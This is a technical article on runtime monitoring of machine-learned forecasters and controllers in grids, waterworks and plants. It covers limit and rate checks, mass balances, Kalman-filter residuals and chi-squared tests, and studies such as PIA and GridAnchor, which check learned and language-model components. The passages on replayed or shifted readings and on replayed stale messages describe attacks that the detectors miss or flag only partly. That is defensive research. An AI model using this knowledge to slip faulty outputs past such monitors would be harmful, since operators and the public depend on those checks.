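# Runtime monitoring of learned controllers and forecasters in critical infrastructure

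## Learned forecasters and controllers in infrastructure, and where a monitor sits

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates, rather than testing it before it goes into service. In power grids, waterworks, process plants and telecom networks, the monitored system increasingly contains a machine-learned component, usually a forecaster or a controller. A learned forecaster is a model fitted to data that predicts a quantity operators use for planning, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. A learned controller is a model, fitted to data or trained by trial and error, that chooses set-points (target values for lower-level equipment) or direct commands to actuators such as valves, pumps and fans. A monitor is a separate program that checks the component while it runs and raises an alarm or triggers a response.

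### From sensor to command

At PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 US states, software forecasts load (electricity demand) every hour. As PJM describes it in Anastasio's *Short-Term Load Forecasting* (2020), the software collects new load measurements, weather readings and forecasts, and estimates of the solar power that customers generate for themselves. It runs the forecasting models on these data and passes the results to operators, who use their experience and judgement to adjust the figures for the current and next day. Another program joins the latest measured loads to the hourly forecast with a smooth curve, which gives a value for every five minutes of the next six hours. The curve is used mainly in security-constrained economic dispatch, a program that finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet the load without overloading a line (PJM, 2023). The program's results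 go to power plants as dispatch orders.

The measurements at the start of such a chain are noisy and incomplete, so control centres commonly begin with state estimation, which computes the system's most likely condition from redundant measurements.

A controller's path is shorter, and it closes on itself. Kwon, Park and Kim (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a learned controller for the pump of a hydroelectric storage plant. The model reads the state of the plant and puts out a number between −1 and 1. Software smooths that number into $\bar a$ and converts it into a speed command:

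$$\omega^{\text{ref}} = \left[\,\omega_r + \Delta\omega_{\max}\,\bar a\,\right]_{\omega_{\min}}^{\omega_{\max}}$$

Here $\omega_r$ is the rated speed, $\Delta\omega_{\max}$ is the largest speed change the model may command, and the brackets clip the result to the drive's limits. The change in pump speed alters the flow, and the new flow is part of the model's next input.

Two invented systems serve as numerical examples. The first is a load forecaster for a region with a load of about 8,000 MW. Its hourly errors normally have a standard deviation of 100 MW, or 1.25 percent of load. The second is a learned controller for a pump that fills a water tank. The tank overflows at 4 m and has a base of 100 square metres, so each cubic metre of water raises the level by 1 cm. If the pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour more than the town draws, the level rises 1 cm a minute, and a tank at 3 m overflows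 after 100 minutes.

### What is in service, and what is still simulation

Load forecasting is an established use of learned models. PJM counts its hourly seven-day forecast among its first applications of machine learning. PJM produces the forecast with several neural networks and with algorithms that search for similar past days, and dispatchers modify the output throughout their shift.

Great Britain's system operator, NESO, has more recently added a learned forecaster, Quartz Solar, which combines satellite images with weather data to predict solar generation up to 36 hours ahead. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes it as fully integrated into the control room, where staff use it to decide how much reserve to hold. In November 2025, pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* reported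 it as newly deployed and credited it with halving forecast errors. *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m*, from the developer, Open Climate Fix, makes the narrower claim that it halves *large* errors. Large errors are the ones that matter for reserve planning, but the two claims would call for different checks.

Learned controllers with authority to act are rarer. At Google's data centres, a model recommended cooling settings from 2016, and people carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, described a version that acted by itself. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from possible actions, and the system chose the actions that would use the least energy while meeting its safety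 constraints. Google reported savings of around 30 percent. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists this as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without a public primary source. This classification matters less for monitoring than the fact that the networks predict a temperature for each action, which a monitor can later compare with the measured temperature. If a model maps sensor readings straight to commands without making such a prediction, the monitor needs its own reference model.

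The clearest case in a process plant is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, though nearly everything known about it comes from the companies involved. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Engineers trained a controller on a simulator of the plant, and for six months operators reviewed its suggestions and typed in the ones they accepted. The controller then ran the valves by itself for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2023), the maker, announced its formal adoption in March 2023 and claimed that it cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report from the company's 2026 user conference, states that the controller has worked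 for more than four years, inside rule-based limits and with the plant's ordinary alarms and interlocks active.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that several operators telephoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The company says nothing was wrong, but someone watching only the valves could hardly have told an unfamiliar good action from a faulty one.

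Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent field trial in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their controller learned only from logged data, then set fan speeds and valve openings in a commercial data centre for a total of 2,000 hours. They report that it cut cooling energy by 14 to 21 percent and violated no safety limits.

Water utilities look more cautious. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes a 31-month project to pilot AI guidance for operators at two US plants. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* describes a planned test of learned disinfection control. The invented pump controller, which acts without human approval, therefore goes beyond what these utilities have announced. Much of the published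 work on learned control has been tested only in simulation, including Kwon and colleagues' controller, which cut an index of wear by up to about 56 percent. Such figures should be discounted somewhat, because the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment lags behind the development of algorithms and that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulated performance.

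In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance that sorts uses of AI by the Purdue model, a standard layering of industrial networks. Level 0 holds sensors and actuators, which supply training data. At level 1, small pre-trained models run inside local controllers, for tasks such as spotting anomalies, balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. At level 2, where operators supervise a process or production line, models search its data for early signs of equipment trouble. At level 3, which covers a whole site, models predict maintenance needs and advise operators. Large language models mostly belong to levels 4 and 5, the business networks. A load forecaster fits level 3 best because it supports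 operators' decisions. The ENEOS controller fits none of the examples well because it moves valves, whereas the entries for supervisory systems describe models that analyse and advise.

### Five ways a component goes wrong

A faulty sensor can still give plausible readings. Suppose the tank's level gauge sticks at 2.5 m. The controller keeps the pump on, and the operator's screen shows a steady level, well inside its limits. The only signs of the fault are that the line is flatter than usual and the pump has run longer than is consistent with the displayed level.

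Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation a model learned, that makes the model less accurate. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs move away from the training data, from concept drift, in which the same inputs come to imply a different answer. In an example charted by PJM, midday load on April days fell in its Mid-Atlantic region between 2016 and 2023 as customers installed solar panels, whose output the grid operator sees only as lower demand. A forecaster trained on 2016 data would keep predicting the old midday load. Its operator would see forecasts that were slightly too high at noon in clear weather, with the error growing a little each spring and no single day standing out.

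Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a controller kept working despite drift or was updated. Yokogawa wrote in 2023 that the ENEOS model stayed in use unchanged after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to Yokogawa's customer story, a new version of the model started running in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but only the first would be evidence of robustness.

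An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the model was trained on, and it can occur while every sensor and program is working correctly. One example is a heat wave two degrees Fahrenheit hotter than any on record. On PJM's hottest days, each extra degree adds about 2,600 MW, or at least 1.6 percent of load. If the invented region responded in proportion, a forecaster that missed the effect of those two degrees would fall about 250 MW short. The operator would see a normal-looking forecast and then a run of large errors in one direction, on a day everyone knew to be unusual. Controllers face a further difficulty because, as Zhan and colleagues point out, historical plant data were produced by conventional controllers and so cover a narrow range of conditions. A learned controller that finds better settings than its predecessor may, in doing so, move the plant into states its training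 data barely cover.

Software and unit errors tend to start at a definite moment, often just after an update. If a weather feed switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a July afternoon is reported as 32, and the forecaster predicts the load of a freezing day. The operator sees a sudden, absurd jump. A clock that is one hour off is less obvious because the forecast keeps its usual shape, with the peak at the wrong time. In the pump station, a gauge that starts reporting centimetres instead of metres sends 250 where the controller expects 2.5. The controller registers the tank as overfull and stops the pump, and the first sign in the town may be falling pressure.

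A manipulated input can produce any of these patterns, or none. If an attacker replaces the true level with a believable signal around 2.5 m, including small ripples, the signal hides real changes as a stuck gauge would, but without the suspicious flat line, so the operator sees normal readings. The five classes overlap, and Naveed and colleagues group noise, drifted data and malicious inputs under out-of-distribution data. Sorting by cause is still useful because a stuck gauge needs a technician, drift needs retraining, and an attack needs an investigation.

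### The four places to look

Before the model uses its inputs, a monitor can check whether the readings are present, recent, in the right units, and similar to the training data. This gives the earliest warning, but it cannot show whether an odd input affects the result, and it misses any fault inside the model.

A monitor can look at the model's internals. Google's controller estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. When a forecaster consists of several models, as PJM's does, their disagreement is a similar signal and is easy to compute. However, both signals come from the components being monitored, and models that share training data can agree on a wrong forecast.

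The third place for a monitor is at the output, before anything acts on it. In Google's system, the local equipment checked each command against its own constraints, and the rule-based limits at ENEOS confine the controller in a similar way. Engineers can build this kind of check without understanding how the model produced its output. However, the check lets through commands that are generally permissible but wrong at that moment, such as "pump on" when the tank is nearly full and the gauge is stuck.

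Finally, a monitor can watch the physical result, such as the measured temperature, the water level, or the load that customers drew. Naveed and colleagues' basic architecture for machine-learning monitors captures only inputs and predictions, but infrastructure usually has instruments on the plant as well. Results reflect faults from every earlier stage, including ones nobody anticipated. But they arrive last, and they come through sensors, so a monitor that reads the same stuck gauge as the controller gets no new information from it. In a water tank, a separate float switch near the rim would help more than a second program reading the same gauge.

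### Why a good test result is not enough

Test accuracy is an average over past conditions. The load forecaster's 100 MW figure covers hours when the feeds worked and the region behaved much as it had before, so it does not show how the forecaster would perform if a feed broke next month. Naveed and colleagues add that testing cannot cover every situation a learned system may encounter, and they treat monitoring as a way to continue testing during operation.

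The field trial by Zhan and colleagues is good evidence that the controller works but weak evidence about rare events. If violations occurred at random at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would exclude, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above roughly 3 in 2,000 hours, or one every 670 hours. There could still be about 13 violations a year.

Forecasters and controllers also differ in when their mistakes become known. In PJM's 2020 schedule, the day-ahead forecast went out at 10:15 a.m. Its error for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. the next day was unknown for almost 32 hours, during which operators relied on forecasts to decide which power plants to start. Naveed and colleagues note that true values are often missing at runtime, so monitors use changes in the inputs or predictions instead. The delay leaves time for corrections, and PJM reran its commitment of plants with an updated forecast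 at 2:15 p.m. on the day the first forecast went out. PJM also reruns its models afterwards on the weather that occurred, a "backcast", which helps to separate errors in the weather forecast from the models' own.

A controller's mistake takes effect as soon as the actuator moves, and its consequences affect the controller's next decision. Evidence of the mistake may be available within minutes, but by then the mistake has already caused damage. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can grow before operators notice them.

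### Residuals, thresholds and delay

Most monitors turn these comparisons into a residual, the difference between a measured or claimed value and the value a reference model predicts. For the tank the reference can be simple arithmetic:

$$r = h_{\text{now}} - \left(h_{\text{before}} + \frac{(q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}})\,\Delta t}{100}\right)$$

The levels $h$ are in metres, the flows $q$ are in cubic metres per hour, $\Delta t$ is the elapsed time in hours, and 100 is the area of the tank in square metres. With the gauge stuck at 2.5 m and a surplus inflow of 60 cubic metres per hour, the level should have risen by 10 cm after ten minutes. The gauge shows no rise, so the residual is −10 cm. For the load forecaster, the residual is the actual load minus the forecast, which can be computed only once the hour is over. If a check is needed sooner, the monitor can subtract a simpler model's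 forecast from the learned one.

The monitor raises an alarm when a test statistic exceeds a threshold. If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 MW, a threshold of 300 MW in either direction gives a false-alarm rate (the share of tests that raise an alarm when nothing is wrong) of 0.27 percent, or about 24 false alarms a year with hourly tests. At 200 MW the rate is 4.6 percent, or more than one false alarm a day. The higher threshold takes longer to detect a fault, however. If a fault adds a constant 200 MW to every error, and errors in successive hours are independent, the detection delay (the time from the start of the fault to the alarm) averages about six hours at 300 MW and two hours at 200 MW.

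The frequency of testing also matters. At one test a minute, the same 0.27 percent chance of a false alarm gives the pump station about four false alarms a day. Once the level has reached 3 m with the pump station pumping 60 cubic metres an hour more than demand, the alarm and the operator's response must together take less than 100 minutes.

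## Checking outputs against limits, rates of change and physical laws

### Fixed limits, and limits by season and hour

A residual needs a reference, and the cheapest reference is a pair of constants. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a value $x_t$ leaves the range

$$L \le x_t \le U$$

For the tank, $L$ is 0 and $U$ is 4 m, so a gauge that switches to centimetres fails the check at its first reading of 250. For the load forecaster, suppose the region's load ranges from 5,000 MW on a spring night to 12,000 MW on a hot afternoon. Limits at those values catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a forecast of 8,600 MW for an October afternoon when customers draw 8,000 MW. That forecast is wrong by 600 MW, six times the normal standard deviation, but it is near the middle of the yearly range.

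On 19 August 2025, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) received forecasts that were plausible but wrong. According to AEMO's account, quoted in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* on the electricity-market news site WattClarity, a software update at a forecasting firm set the output forecasts for 34 renewable plants to zero. AEMO's dispatch program therefore planned for no power from them, but the plants kept generating, and a surplus of about 1,550 MW pushed the grid's frequency above its normal band. Checking the forecasts against a fixed range would not have caught the error, because every such plant produces nothing at some hours. The fault would have looked the same whether or not a learned model produced the forecasts.

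Limits can vary with the month $m$ and the hour $h$:

$$L_{m,h} \le x_t \le U_{m,h}$$

Engineers usually set these limits by taking the lowest and highest values of past years and adding a margin. If July afternoons in the invented region have never fallen below 9,500 MW, the monitor catches the forecaster that has read Celsius as Fahrenheit and predicts a freezing day's 8,500 MW. A lower limit for midday would also have flagged the zeros for the Australian solar farms, but not those for wind farms, whose output can drop to zero at any hour. The October forecast still passes if past loads for that month and hour span 7,300 to 9,300 MW. Narrow limits can also cause false alarms, because a record heat wave can push a correct forecast past the old maximum on the day when operators most need it.

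### Limits on the rate of change

A third kind of limit applies to the step from one value to the next:

$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| \le R$$

Sometimes the equipment determines $R$. If the pump can deliver at most 360 cubic metres an hour, the level cannot rise faster than 3.6 m an hour, or 6 cm a minute. Even with noise of about 2 cm in each reading, a jump of more than 15 cm in a minute is almost certainly a false reading. The check catches sudden faults such as a unit change or the Australian zeros, but it misses slow drift and never catches a stuck gauge, because the reading doesn't change. To detect a stuck gauge, the monitor also needs an alarm for when a reading varies less than its usual noise.

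AEMO has applied a rate check to its dispatch program for years. The program is an optimiser and not a learned model, but it has the same weakness of turning a bad input into a confident output. AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) compares each five-minute interval with the one before. In compact form, the procedure flags a region when both of these hold:

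$$|P_i-P_{i-1}| > Y\max\{X,\ \min(|P_i|,|P_{i-1}|)\} \quad\text{and}\quad |F_i-F_{i-1}| > Z$$

$P$ is the price and $F$ is the flow on a link to a neighbouring region. In most regions, $X$ is 20 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour and $Y$ is 3. $Z$ ranges from 100 to 500 MW, depending on the link and direction. Staff then have 30 minutes to look for a wrong input. If they find one, the last prices not under review replace the suspect prices, which otherwise stand if staff reach no decision in time.

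AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022) reports that the rules flagged 616 intervals in 2021, of which five contained a wrong input. A year has about 105,000 five-minute intervals, so the false-alarm rate was below 0.6 percent, but more than 99 percent of the alarms were false. Most came from generators changing their bids or from network limits coming into force. On 28 March alone, flow changes of 80 to 83 MW on the Terranora link set off 16 alarms, because the limit was then 80 MW. Staff reviewing the alarms mistakenly cleared three of the five real cases, including two caused by lost telemetry.

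Australia's market rules once required that most flagged intervals contain a wrong input or directly follow one. The Australian Energy Market Commission's *Final Rule Determination* (2009) removed that standard. Because errors were so rare, a rate check could hardly have met it without limits wide enough to miss real faults.

### A second, simpler forecast

None of these limits takes account of what the load should be on a particular day. A second model does, and for a load forecast the simplest is the load in the same hour last week:

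$$d_t = f_t - y_{t-168}$$

Here $f_t$ is the forecast, $y$ is the measured load, and 168 is the number of hours in a week. The monitor can compute $d_t$ as soon as the forecast goes out.

How much this check catches depends on how accurate the simple model is. Suppose that in ordinary weeks $d_t$ has a standard deviation of 300 MW, mostly because the weather changes. With a threshold of 900 MW, a forecast that is 600 MW too high raises an alarm in a given hour only about 16 percent of the time, when the weather pushes the difference further in the same direction. A threshold of 600 MW catches half of such errors but produces more than one false alarm a day. If an engineer corrects last week's load for temperature, and this reduces the standard deviation to 150 MW, a threshold of 450 MW catches about 84 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.27 percent.

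However, the correction makes the monitor depend on the weather feed. If that feed changes units, both forecasts move together and the difference between them may stay small. Last week's uncorrected load is a worse forecast, but it would expose the fault because it does not use the feed. It is also a poor check at certain times, such as public holidays and the week after each one.

In the Australian case, AEMO had its own forecasts as an alternative to the firm's, and the event ended when it switched to them. The frequency peaked at 50.21 Hz, against a nominal 50 Hz, according to AEMO's quarterly report, as cited in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025).

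### Mass and power balances

Conservation laws give a stronger reference because they hold in any season and at any load. With an inflow of 360 and an outflow of 180 cubic metres an hour, the tank's level should rise 0.30 m in ten minutes. If the gauge reports a rise of only 0.05 m, the residual has a magnitude of 0.25 m. Sensor noise is only 0.02 m, so the discrepancy seems clearly real. Yet both gauge readings, 0.05 m apart, would pass every limit described so far.

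The margin is smaller than it looks, because the residual contains two level readings and two flow readings, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their standard deviations combine as

$$\sigma_r = \sqrt{2\sigma_h^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta t}{100}\right)^2\left(\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2\right)}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the error of one level reading and the other two are the errors of the flow meters.

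| Errors counted | Spread of the residual | Residual of 0.25 m, in spreads |
|---|---|---|
| One level reading | 0.020 m | 12.5 |
| Both level readings | 0.028 m | 8.8 |
| Both readings, flow meters with 5% error | 0.044 m | 5.7 |
| Both readings, flow meters with 10% error | 0.073 m | 3.4 |

Waiting longer helps only up to a point. The level gauge's error stays the same size as the missing water accumulates, but the error from a flow meter that reads 5 percent high accumulates too. In this example, the residual never exceeds about 7.5 spreads, however long the monitor waits. There is also little time to wait, because a surplus of 180 cubic metres an hour takes the tank from 3 m to overflowing in 33 minutes.

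Smaller surpluses are harder to detect. If the gauge sticks at 2.5 m while the pump delivers 240 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 180, the residual after ten minutes is 0.10 m. With 5 percent meter errors, that is 2.7 spreads, below a threshold of three. After twenty minutes the residual reaches about 3.5 spreads, and an alarm is likely.

A mass balance can reveal a discrepancy but cannot identify its cause, because a stuck gauge, a faulty flow meter and a burst pipe between meter and tank can all produce the same residual. It also cannot detect a bad decision. If the learned controller overfills the tank while every instrument works, the residual stays at zero. A limit on the tank level detects this, which is a good reason to keep the weaker checks after adding the mass balance.

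Engineers can find balances in recorded data instead of deriving them from drawings. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a method that regresses changes in tank level on all the metered flows and keeps an equation if it explains at least 60 percent of the variation. The physical balance is exact, so this low threshold reflects how noisy plant instruments are. The method sets its tolerance at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residuals seen in normal operation. If the invented tank had normally distributed meter errors of 5 percent, the tolerance would be about 0.22 m, and the residual of 0.25 m would only just exceed it.

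Plausible rules often fail on real data. *INVARLLM* (2024) used a language model to propose physical rules for a water-treatment testbed, then tested them statistically against the testbed's records. Five of the nine rules passed. Adding the flows from other connected pipes to one weak rule's balance raised its score from 0.348 to 0.712, above the pass mark of 0.386.

### PIA: a language model that writes the residuals

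Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, automate that cycle of proposing, testing and repairing. A language model receives a short description of the plant and a set of tools for trying out formulas on normal operating data. It writes residuals of the form

$$r_{k,t} = g_k - \theta_k^{\top}\begin{bmatrix} h_k \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The language model selects the target $g_k$ and the inputs $h_k$, and ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients $\theta_k$. For the hypothetical tank, $g$ could be the ten-minute change in level and $h$ the two flows. The fit should then return coefficients near $+1/600$ and $-1/600$, so the language model would not need the tank's area.

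The tools measure how well a candidate fits data not used to fit it, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it reacts when software shifts a signal by half a standard deviation. The language model revises its set of residuals, then submits between 4 and 24. It never has access to attack data. In operation, a fixed program scales each residual so that 1 marks the edge of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the largest exceeds a threshold. The residual that contributes most to an alarm indicates which component is suspect. A design session with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 194 seconds. The finished detector has about twenty formulas, makes no calls to the language model, and processes three months of hourly data in 33 milliseconds.

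The test used BATADAL, a public benchmark from a competition to detect attacks on a water network with seven tanks and eleven pumps. It includes 43 hourly signals, a year of normal data and two sets of seven attacks, with each attack lasting 24 to 110 hours. In most attacks, the attacker hides the effect by replaying old readings or shifting current ones. On the final set, PIA with Opus reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attack hours and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.878, compared with 0.504 for the best of six statistical and learned detectors. PIA's alarms were on during 87 percent of attack hours, compared with 35 percent for that detector, and roughly one alarm hour in ten was false for both.

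PIA's advantage came from the concealed attacks. On four of these, its alarm covered between 82 and 99 percent of the attack, while no competing method covered more than 36 percent. In one of the four, the attacker replayed old pressure readings from a pump station. Each reading was normal, but they no longer agreed with live readings from a neighbouring station on the same main. PIA flagged only 19 percent of another attack, in which the attacker altered the tank-level reading sent to the controller while the level reported to the monitor stayed in its normal band, because the data PIA received contained almost no inconsistency.

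The F1 score fell by 0.28 when the language model wrote residuals from the description alone, without testing them on data. The score was still 0.858 when the model had data but only anonymous signal names. Testing each residual therefore mattered more than knowledge of hydraulics.

These results are encouraging, but all of them come from simulated water systems. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) notes that BATADAL relies exclusively on hydraulic simulation, and an earlier paper, *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), found a flaw in the dataset. After an attack meant to make a tank overflow, the system returns at once to its regular cycle, although an overfull tank should need time to drain. A method that relies on physical consistency can be expected to do well where a simulator enforces the physics, and the noise of real flow meters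 would probably reduce its margin.

The comparison also leaves out the most relevant rival, a detector built on a model of the network. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) reports that the only such detector among the seven entries in the original competition did best. None of PIA's six rivals contains such a model, so the results show that its residuals beat detectors without physical structure, but not that they match those an engineer would write by hand. Hourly readings suit attacks that last for days, but if a tank overflows in 100 minutes, the monitor would get only one or two readings.

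### GridAnchor: checking what AI agents claim

In PIA the suspect values are sensor readings. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, check the numbers that learned components pass to each other. Their simulated system has a forecaster, a state estimator and a dispatcher, which is a very small language model that sets battery power and limits renewable output every 15 minutes. Each treats the others' outputs as if they were measurements. GridAnchor sits between these components and the grid and computes several residuals, among them a power balance:

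$$r^{\text{bal}} = P_0 - \Big(-\sum_n p_n + P_{\text{loss}}\Big)$$

$P_0$ is the power measured at the substation, $p_n$ is the forecast net power that node $n$ feeds into the grid, and $P_{\text{loss}}$ is the estimated loss in the lines. An envelope residual measures how far a renewable forecast exceeds the highest output in the training data for that month and quarter-hour. It has no lower limit for renewables, so it would miss a forecast that is wrongly zero. A temporal residual measures the change since the last accepted value and would respond to a sudden drop to zero. Other residuals compare reported voltages with meter readings and with a simplified grid model.

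GridAnchor feeds all the residuals to a small neural network, trained on artificial errors, which scores every claim, rather than applying a limit to each residual. If a claim looks false, the system substitutes a safer value, asks the dispatcher again, and if necessary changes its command by the smallest amount that keeps voltages within limits.

Bahi and Masrur tested this on a simulated rural network of 97 medium-voltage nodes, with errors such as unit slips, swapped values and stale messages. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and would be about 0.04 for guessing here. GridAnchor scored 0.846 and the best of six competing detectors scored 0.837, a difference too small to establish from the test days. One competitor, which used only fixed ranges, the seasonal envelope and limits on the rate of change, scored 0.742. With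 false alarms allowed on 1 percent of correct messages, these simple rules caught 72 percent of the faulty messages and GridAnchor caught 81 percent.

The best check depended on the component. On the dispatcher's messages, which physics constrains, GridAnchor scored 0.905 and its best rival, the plain rules, scored 0.739. On forecasts, a comparison with five independently trained forecasters scored 0.986 and GridAnchor scored 0.856, because errors in single loads are too small to show up in the power balance. The network's 96 loads together peak at 10.6 MW, or about 0.11 MW each, so a 10 percent error in one of them is about 0.01 MW. The substation meter's 0.5 percent noise on a flow of 10 MW is 0.05 MW, which hides the error, and only a second forecast can reveal it. GridAnchor flagged just 27 percent of the load errors that the forecaster made on its own. It also did badly on old messages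 repeated whole, since a coherent old message satisfies most of the physical relations.

When the components controlled the simulated grid for 16 days with no checks on their commands, 0.07 percent of voltage values left the permitted band. With the plain rules 0.0022 percent did, and with GridAnchor none did, but the difference between these two results was not statistically significant. The plain rules also used GridAnchor's repair step, so much of the improvement over unchecked control came from that step. The study was done entirely in simulation, and it used the same grid model to generate the data and to determine which claims counted as errors.

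### Incomplete rules, and rules that age

Hand-written rules catch only the faults that somebody anticipated. AEMO's rate check covered only energy prices and flows between regions, but in 2022 two wrong inputs distorted the prices of frequency reserves. AEMO responded in December 2023 by adding a fixed limit that flagged any region whose reserve requirement exceeded 500 MW.

That limit soon became too low. The reserve must cover the largest single loss a region could credibly suffer. During line outages in March and April 2026, that was sometimes the loss of an interconnector that by then regularly carried more than 800 MW, so correct requirements exceeded 500 MW for long periods. AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in the Automated Procedures* (2026) reports 6,650 automatic notices sent between January and 7 April. Participants complained about the notices, although one alarm can produce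 several of them.

Learned detectors can become outdated, just as simple rules can. GridAnchor needs fresh calibration after any change to the grid, its meters or the components it checks. When Bahi and Masrur moved its trained model to a second simulated grid, two competing methods that they had refitted there did better. Simple rules also run faster. In that study they took 0.9 milliseconds per step, while the comparison with several models took about 100. Rules are also easy to explain. AEMO's engineers could trace the large number of notices to one number, which they changed 18 days after opening a consultation. An engineer can similarly repair PIA's formulas by replacing one relation and leaving the rest alone, though Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues did not test how well this works after a plant has changed.

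Independence from the training data is an advantage, but only some rules are fully independent. Rules based on the height of a tank or the conservation of water do not depend on past data. A seasonal envelope and PIA's fitted coefficients do, so a fault or an unusual year in the records can distort both the forecaster and the rule that checks it.

Rules need regular updates. AEMO's *Amendment of trigger thresholds in automated procedures consultation* (2026), which ended with a determination in September, proposed new limits for existing links, for one about to enter service, and for temporary abnormal conditions. Raising a limit can let more errors through. AEMO's new reserve limit is 1,000 MW, so a wrong input that calls for 900 MW of reserve now passes, although the old limit would have flagged it.

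## Statistical tests on residuals

The tolerance on the tank's mass balance came from adding up meter errors by hand for one ten-minute interval. A Kalman filter, which combines a model of the plant with each new measurement, predicts the next reading at every step and calculates the typical size of the prediction error. An engineer can then choose a false-alarm rate and derive the alarm threshold from that rate and the typical error.

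### Predicting the next reading

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, set out the standard method for a plant that responds linearly:

$$x_{k+1} = Fx_k + Gu_k + v_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + \eta_k$$

Here $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ is the known input, and $y$ is the vector of sensor readings. The matrices $F$, $G$ and $C$ describe how the state evolves, how the input changes it, and what the sensors measure. The random disturbances $v$ have covariance $R_1$, and the sensor noise $\eta$ has covariance $R_2$.

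The filter begins each step with a prediction $\hat x_k$. When the readings arrive, it computes the residual and uses part of it to correct the next prediction:

$$r_k = y_k - C\hat x_k, \qquad \hat x_{k+1} = F\hat x_k + Gu_k + Lr_k$$

On a steady plant, the covariance $P$ of the prediction error settles at a constant value, which follows from $F$, $C$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The residual then has a mean of zero and the covariance

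$$\Sigma = CPC^{\top} + R_2$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the prediction, and the second is the noise in the readings. The gain $L = FPC^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}$ minimizes the prediction error.

For the tank, the state is the level, and $F$ and $C$ are both 1. The known input is metered inflow minus metered outflow. Suppose the gauge gives one reading a minute with 2 cm of noise, and unmetered changes in flow move the level by a random 0.5 cm a minute. $P$ then solves $P^2 = 0.25\,(P+4)$, which gives 1.13 square centimetres. The residual has a variance of 5.13 square centimetres, or a standard deviation of 2.27 cm. The gain is 0.22, so the filter moves its estimate by 22 percent of the residual after each reading.

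### The chi-squared test

A plant with several sensors produces several residuals at once, and they are usually correlated because they share a prediction. The chi-squared test reduces them to one number:

$$z_k = r_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r_k$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each residual by its normal standard deviation and accounts for correlation between residuals. Suppose two residuals have a correlation of 0.8 and each lies 1.5 standard deviations from zero. If they have the same sign, $z$ is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If they have opposite signs, $z$ is 22.5, although neither residual alone would cross a limit of three standard deviations.

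When the noise follows a bell curve, this scaling is equivalent to turning the $m$ residuals into $m$ independent standard normal variables and adding their squares. Each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The sum $z$ therefore has a mean of $m$ and a variance of $2m$, and it follows the chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. The threshold $\alpha$ for a false-alarm rate $A$ is the value that $z$ exceeds with probability $A$. With two sensors the formula is short:

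$$\Pr(z>\alpha) = e^{-\alpha/2}, \qquad \alpha = -2\ln A$$

This gives a threshold of 9.21 for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and 4.60 for 10 percent.

Because the test uses only one step at a time, it can miss a slowly growing fault. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 3 m while the true level rises 1 cm a minute. After the first minute, the reading is 1 cm below the prediction. But each correction moves the next prediction towards the faulty reading by 22 percent of the residual, so the residual levels off near 4.5 cm, which is two spreads, and $z$ settles near 4. A limit of three spreads, or $z = 9$, will usually produce no alarm before the tank overflows. A threshold of 4 would not help, because a healthy gauge exceeds it about 65 times a day. The plain ten-minute mass balance reaches a residual of 10 cm on the same fault, because it does not correct its prediction towards the gauge reading.

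### Finding the bad meter in a power grid

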